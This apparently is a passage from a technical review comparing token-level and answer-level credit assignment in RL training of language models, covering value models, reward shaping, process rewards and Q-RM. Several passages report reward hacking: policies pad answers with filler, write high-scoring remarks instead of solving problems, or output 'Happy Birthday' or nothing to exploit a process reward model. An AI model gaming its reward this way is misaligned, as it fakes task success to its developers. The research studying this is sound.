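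Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds and compared ways of carrying information from one round to the next. When the policy restarted from the supervised model in each round, every way of combining old and new labels kept the gold score positive at KL divergences where the first-round policy had collapsed. Fitting the reward model to all the labels collected so far worked best, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200. Using only the newest labels, or a fixed-size sample from all rounds, helped less. Averaging several reward models helped little with 70-million-parameter models. With 160-million-parameter models, taking either their average or their lowest score came close to pooling all the labels by the fourth round.

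The gains flattened after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four. Restarting the policy each round was the safest choice. A policy that continued from its previous version couldn't recover once it had overoptimised, even with newer labels, and its average gold score didn't rise above zero in the last two rounds. Because distances don't accumulate across rounds when the policy restarts, these results test Gao and colleagues' formula only loosely, but they are consistent with its diminishing returns. The pooled reward model had both more labels and newer ones, so the results also combine two benefits. Pooling beat the fixed-size sample, so the number of labels clearly matters. The version that used only the newest labels had no more than the first round did and still avoided the collapse, so how recent the labels are matters too.

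When new labels are available, VPO reverses its sign and favours reward functions that predict higher rewards. The policy then tries answers that might be good, and the next labels show whether they are. On summarisation, with a language model as the labeller, VPO won about 45% and lost 41% of direct comparisons with a version of DPO that also received new labels. The lead is small and would be more convincing if repeated with human labellers.

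Pooling old and new data causes a problem for a value model that it doesn't cause for a reward model. An old label on A then C is still correct, but the old answers reflect how often the old policy wrote C. Suppose half the answers beginning with A come from the old policy, which follows A with C 30% of the time, and half from the new policy, which does so 90% of the time. A value function fitted to all of them predicts 0.6 after A, the same as for B, when the current value is 0.9. Reweighting the old answers by how likely the new policy is to write them would fix the average. But the weights multiply over hundreds of tokens, so a few become enormous and many fall close to zero, which makes the estimate very noisy.

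A value model therefore also needs recent continuations from the current policy, with a score for each. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) takes them from a sliding buffer of recent answers. Its value estimator uses the policy's internal signals as input and trains alongside the policy, so answers from older versions of the policy drop out of the training data. The policy writes two answers to each prompt, and the estimator predicts the baseline for one from the signals of the other. A program scores each new answer automatically.

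When the training data are human preferences, a reward model can supply those scores, so people need to label new answers only when the reward model has drifted too far. Wolf and colleagues updated their reward model every 6,000 PPO steps, whereas PPO updates its critic at every step. Without a reward model, a developer who fits values directly to human choices would need new human judgements for every refit.

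## Whether token-level values train better than one score per answer

Keeping value estimates accurate requires repeated sampling and scoring. This work is worthwhile only if training on these values produces a better policy than training on a single score per answer.

Suppose one token in a 500-token answer decides whether the answer succeeds. If the answer fails, a method that uses only the final score lowers the probability of all 500 tokens. Accurate token-level values would fall at the deciding token and stay level elsewhere, so training could leave the other 499 alone. But a developer has to turn these values into a training signal, and the most obvious way to do that fails badly.

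### Adding up values pays for length

A token's value is a prediction of the whole final reward. PPO takes a reward at each step and credits each token with the sum of the rewards from that step onward. If a developer uses values as these rewards, PPO counts the same final reward once per token.

In the two-token example, suppose the policy can also pad B with filler tokens that leave the reward at 0.6. The value at the prompt is 0.45.

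| Answer | Final reward | Value after each token | Sum of values | Sum of changes in value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, C | 1 | 0.3, 1 | 1.3 | +0.55 |
| A, D | 0 | 0.3, 0 | 0.3 | −0.45 |
| B, any | 0.6 | 0.6, 0.6 | 1.2 | +0.15 |
| B, four fillers | 0.6 | 0.6 five times | 3.0 | +0.15 |

The padded answer has by far the largest sum of values, and more filler would raise that sum without limit. The arbitrary constant in preference scores can reverse this effect. A reward model that scored every answer 1 lower would fit the comparisons equally well, but the value after B would be −0.4. The padded answer would then total −2.0 and the short one −0.8, so training would favour answers that stop as soon as possible.

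Changes in value avoid both problems because the intermediate values cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\big] = V(s_T) - V(s_0) = r(x,y) - V(x)$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens, and the value of a finished answer is its reward. Filler doesn't change the value, so it gets no reward. Nikulkov splits a reward model's final score into token contributions in the same way. DVPO also gives each token a value, but it uses the Q-value instead of the whole sum to avoid counting the reward repeatedly.

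### Why changes in value are safe

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved a general result about adding rewards to a task. For any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, a developer can add

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for each step without changing which policies are best. Here $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The same paper also proves a converse. Apart from rescaling the reward, any other change may make a worse policy look best, unless one assumes more about the environment. Ng and colleagues traced several well-known failures of added rewards to bonuses that didn't have this form.

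For text, this is the potential shaping described earlier, which shifts the total reward of every answer to a prompt by the same amount. When the value function is the potential, the last token gets the real score minus the value just before it, and every other token gets the change in value it produces.

The guarantee holds even when the values are wrong. If the network predicts 0.8 after A instead of 0.3, A gets +0.35 and C gets +0.2, and the total is still 0.55. An outdated value model can't change the goal as long as the last token gets the real score and training adds up all the changes that follow each token.

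Under those conditions, though, the values add little, because each token gets the same credit as in PPO with $\lambda = 1$, where values are only a baseline. With $\lambda$ below 1, training gives later changes in value less than full weight, so the theorem doesn't protect it from errors in the values. Wiewiora proves a related result for algorithms that learn Q-values in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*. Adding shaping rewards produces the same updates as starting the Q-values from the potential, so shaping only changes where learning starts.

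### Progress under a separate policy

In mathematics, developers often score whole steps of a solution instead of tokens, and call these scores process rewards. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) noted that automatically labelled process rewards had so far improved on outcome rewards by only 1–2%. They proposed rewarding each step by its advantage, which is how much the step changes the chance of reaching the right answer.

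Using the policy's own advantages as an extra reward would achieve nothing. The credit for a step would be $Q^{\pi} + \alpha A^{\pi} = (1+\alpha)Q^{\pi} - \alpha V^{\pi}$, where $\alpha$ sets the weight of the extra reward. The last term is a baseline, so the addition only rescales the usual gradient. Setlur and colleagues therefore measure progress under a different policy $\mu$, which they call the prover, and use

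$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) + \alpha\,A^{\mu}(s,a)$$

as the credit for each step. A network called a process advantage verifier predicts $A^{\mu}$. Its training data come from continuations that the prover writes from many partial solutions.

The prover has to be moderately good for its success rates to differ clearly between steps. Suppose the policy succeeds 10% of the time after one step and 20% after another. A prover that takes the best of four of the policy's attempts succeeds 34% and 59% of the time, which widens the gap from 10 points to 25. With the best of 32 attempts, the rates are 97% and nearly 100%, a gap of only 3 points. Training on a strong prover's Q-values instead of its advantages produced policies that only rephrased the question. A strong prover can still solve the problem after a rephrasing, so that step keeps a high Q-value even though it makes no progress.

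With 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma models on MATH, the method was more than 7% more accurate than training on outcomes alone. It reached the outcome-trained policy's accuracy in about a sixth as many training iterations, though this doesn't count the continuations sampled beforehand to fit the verifier. The 2-billion-parameter prover worked best for both policies.

The verifier stayed frozen throughout. Its predictions describe a fixed prover, so they didn't become outdated, but they can still become unhelpful. In the two-token example, suppose the data policy is the prover and the current policy follows A with C 90% of the time. The credit for A is then $0.9 - 0.15\alpha$ and the credit for B is $0.6 + 0.15\alpha$, so training favours B, the worse opening, once $\alpha$ is above 1. This fits Setlur and colleagues' theory, in which the lower bound on improvement rises with the spread of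 the prover's advantages across the policy's possible steps and falls when those advantages conflict with the policy's own.

### The damage from summed step scores

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, tested the effect of summing process rewards during training. They trained a process reward model on human labels of whether each step was correct. Summing these correctness scores causes the same problem as summing values, because every extra step with a positive score raises the total.

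Their alternative, min-form credit assignment, values each step by the lowest score among that step and those after it, but gives no credit to steps after the worst one. Suppose a solution has four steps with scores of 0.9, 0.8, −0.6 and 0.5.

| Step | Score | Credit from the sum | Credit from the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.6 | −0.6 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | −0.6 |
| 3, wrong | −0.6 | −0.1 | −0.6 |
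| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Summing the scores strongly rewards the opening of a failed solution. Cheng and colleagues multiply each score by a weight proportional to $e^{-\text{score}/0.1}$, which puts nearly all the weight on the lowest score, and then add up the weighted scores with the ordinary summing code.

With summed scores, training collapsed at step 25. The average score on five mathematics benchmarks fell from 39.5 before training to about 30 by step 80. The policy had learned to write high-scoring remarks about how to approach a problem instead of solving it. The next table gives the averages for the min-form version, training on correct final answers only, and both together. The combined version used the correct answers to only a tenth of the problems.

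| Starting model | Before | Step scores | Final answers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

Methods with step scores needed about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500. The 5-point gain in the middle row depends mostly on AMC 2023, which contributes 4.5 points through nine more correct answers out of 40. The gains for the other two models depend less on that benchmark. Cheng and colleagues also report each run's best saved checkpoint, which favours runs that later fail.

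Runs trained on step scores alone later failed. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the min-form policy began to exploit the process reward model at training step 270 by writing "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. Such answers contain no wrong step, and the reward model scores each step without information about whether more will follow. Using the minimum step score removes the reward for length, but it isn't potential-based reward shaping, so the policy is trained to maximize a learned score for its worst step rather than the real goal. Adding some known answers to the training signal prevented this failure.

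### Mathematics on equal computing budgets

Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) made the most careful comparison so far in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* They completed 1,668 training runs on six models of up to 4 billion parameters, and wrote down their hypotheses and main tests before each study. The baseline was GRPO with one correctness score per answer.

Their main token-level method cuts each solution at five points and has the policy complete it several times from each cut. The share of correct completions estimates the value at that cut, and the method scores each segment by the change in value from its start to its end. With four completions per cut, these completions made up 91% of the tokens generated. On the same token budget, GRPO made 584 updates and this method made 50.

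The paper also tested a low-compute critic, a linear regression on the policy's internal activations. One version credited each segment with its change in predicted value, and another used the prediction as a baseline for the final reward. The table gives the difference in accuracy from GRPO, in percentage points, for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

| Source of values | Equal tokens | Equal training time |
|---|---|---|
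| Four continuations per cut | −14.9 | −7.8 |
| Two continuations | −11.2 | −5.1 |
| One continuation | −6.8 | −2.2 |
| Critic, changes in value | −0.4 | −1.2 |
| Critic, baseline | +0.7 | −0.7 |

With the same number of updates, the version with four continuations scored 1.5 points higher than GRPO. So its values helped, but GRPO gained more by using the same computation to generate new answers. In a study with longer solutions, Singh and colleagues trained four variants for as long as GRPO took to use its whole token budget. All four scored lower than GRPO, the closest two by 1.1 points.

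Token-level credit can also make a policy worse even when the updates point in nearly the right direction. In one set of runs, Singh and colleagues gave the sampled values a large weight. Accuracy fell from 25% to 12%, although the updates stayed almost perfectly aligned with an independent estimate of the correct gradient. The policy's KL divergence from its starting point was about 30 times as large as with a small weight.

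These results seem to conflict with VinePPO, where values from nine continuations per step beat both GRPO and RLOO. The training setups differ in several ways, including where they cut the solutions and how often they reuse each batch. Singh and colleagues' solutions were also at most 768 tokens long, and credit assignment should matter more in longer ones. Their result is strongest as evidence against sampling continuations during training, which a value model fitted beforehand doesn't require.

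### Token scores learned from preferences

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models*, fit such a model, the Q-function reward model (Q-RM), to comparisons of whole answers. The network gives each token a score $Z(s_t,a_t)$, and the loss for one comparison is

$$L = -\log\sigma\big(\beta(\bar Z_c - \bar Z_r) - m\big)$$

where $\bar Z_c$ and $\bar Z_r$ are the average token scores of the chosen and rejected answers, $\beta$ is 0.2 and $m$ is a fixed margin of 2. Averaging prevents longer answers from scoring higher just because they have more tokens. During policy training, the advantage is the token's score minus a critic's prediction of it, with a KL penalty. Training never adds up the scores of later tokens, so Q-RM works much like DVPO, and errors in its scores become errors in the goal.

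The derivation begins like the token-level reading of DPO, treating the scores as the logits of a policy whose log-probabilities are optimal advantages. Computing those log-probabilities requires a sum over the whole vocabulary at every token. Chen and colleagues drop that sum by assuming that the optimal policy is nearly certain of each next token, and replace the remaining terms with the constant $m$. However, the requirement that probabilities sum to 1 had determined how credit was divided among tokens. Without it, any division with the same average fits a comparison equally well, so the claim that Q-RM learns Q-values depends on how the network generalises. The assumption of near certainty is also doubtful for open-ended requests with many good answers.

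In the main experiments, a 70-billion-parameter Q-RM trained a 3-billion-parameter policy. For mathematics, the comparisons paired correct answers with incorrect ones. With REINFORCE, the policy reached 72.1% on GSM8K and 34.5% on MATH when trained with Q-RM, compared with 67.6% and 29.6% when trained with a reward model of the same size that scored whole answers. With RLOO, the best method using answer-level scores, the policy reached 69.0% and 31.5%.

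The paper's claim that Q-RM trains 12 times faster on GSM8K comes from a weaker comparison. Its PPO runs discounted rewards by a factor of 0.9 per token, so only 0.5% of the final score remained 50 tokens before the end. An answer-level score could therefore provide little training signal at the beginning of a solution, while Q-RM scored every token directly.

This setting probably also affects the preference results. The next table gives win rates on AlpacaEval after training on UltraFeedback. Besides Q-RM, Chen and colleagues tested four other ways of scoring tokens.

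| Reward signal | PPO | REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|
| One score per answer | 24.5 | 26.4 |
| Final score split by attention weights | 25.6 | 24.9 |
| Log-ratio, cross-entropy loss | 26.5 | 25.6 |
| Log-ratio, DPO loss | 25.6 | 24.3 |
| Averaged token rewards (PGG-RM) | 28.9 | 26.4 |
| Q-RM | 27.2 | 29.3 |

Every token-level signal beat the single score with PPO, but only Q-RM clearly beat it with REINFORCE, where the single score reaches every token at full strength. Much of the apparent advantage of token-level scores under PPO may therefore come from the discount, which weakens the single score at earlier tokens. Q-RM's lead over the single score is nearly 3 points with both algorithms, or about one and a half standard errors. PGG-RM beat Q-RM under PPO, contrary to the abstract's claim that Q-RM consistently outperforms every baseline.

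On QA-Feedback, a question-answering task scored by three separate reward models, Q-RM raised the average score from 0.561 to 0.596 with PPO and from 0.581 to 0.592 with REINFORCE. Both gains are smaller than the reported standard errors, which range from 0.04 to 0.07. DVPO beat GRPO by only 0.2 points on AlpacaEval. Token-level scores have matched or slightly beaten answer-level ones on preference tasks, but the evidence for them is much weaker than in mathematics.

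### Noise in token scores and the case for sentences

A good value model can still give poor token credit, because most tokens change the expected reward very little. The true changes in value along an answer are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the final reward. If the reward for a prompt has a standard deviation of 0.3, the typical change over 500 tokens is $0.3/\sqrt{500}$, or about 0.013 per token. If each prediction has an independent error of 0.05, the measured change has an error of 0.07, about five times the change itself. Over sentences of 25 tokens, the typical change is 0.067, about equal to the error. Neighbouring predictions usually err in the same direction, so the real error is probably smaller, but grouping tokens helps either way. Nikulkov also suspects that true token rewards may be too noisy, and proposes combining them into sentences or steps.

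*S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on the Helpful-Harmless preference data with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma policy. The method replaces each sentence with alternatives and uses the resulting changes in the reward model's score to divide the answer's score among its sentences. A small network then divides each sentence's share among its tokens. The shares always add up to the original score, so the method doesn't reward length. They are also all positive fractions of that score, so a bad sentence in a good answer still gets credit, whereas changes in value could penalise it.

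With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the full method won about 53% of comparisons against PPO with one score per answer and lost 36.5%. The team argues that assigning credit to units smaller than a sentence amplifies noise, and its token-only version was less stable at aggressive learning rates. But at ordinary settings, the token-only version ended with a higher reward than the sentence-only version, and both ended above PPO with a single score. GPT-4o-mini's judgments and a separate reward model's scores also differed on which of these two partial versions came closer to the full method. The experiment supports dividing credit within an answer on preference data, but it doesn't show that sentences are the best unit.

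### When one score is enough

REINFORCE and RLOO beat PPO in the preference experiments of *Back to Basics*, although neither estimates the value of unfinished answers. Cheng and colleagues note that the developers of DeepSeek-R1 listed process reward models among their unsuccessful attempts. Tuning can matter as much as assigning credit more finely. On Qwen3-0.6B, Singh and colleagues raised GRPO's accuracy by 1.9 points by doubling its learning rate, more than the 1.5 points that sampled values gained on another model with the same number of updates.

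A single score also matches the feedback labellers give. A preference for one of two replies may reflect tone, length and completeness together, and the label doesn't identify which sentence mattered. A more detailed signal therefore depends on how a reward model scores partial or altered answers, which people never judged.

Token-level credit methods vary a lot in how much computation they need. *S2T-RLHF* needs extra reward-model calls for every sentence, and PPO's critic is another large network to train. Q-RM scores every token in one pass, the same number an ordinary reward model needs to score the whole answer, so computation is a poor reason to reject it. Its accuracy is harder to judge because the usual test uses finished answers. On GSM8K, the answer-level reward model ranked finished answers more accurately than Q-RM, but Q-RM trained the better policy.
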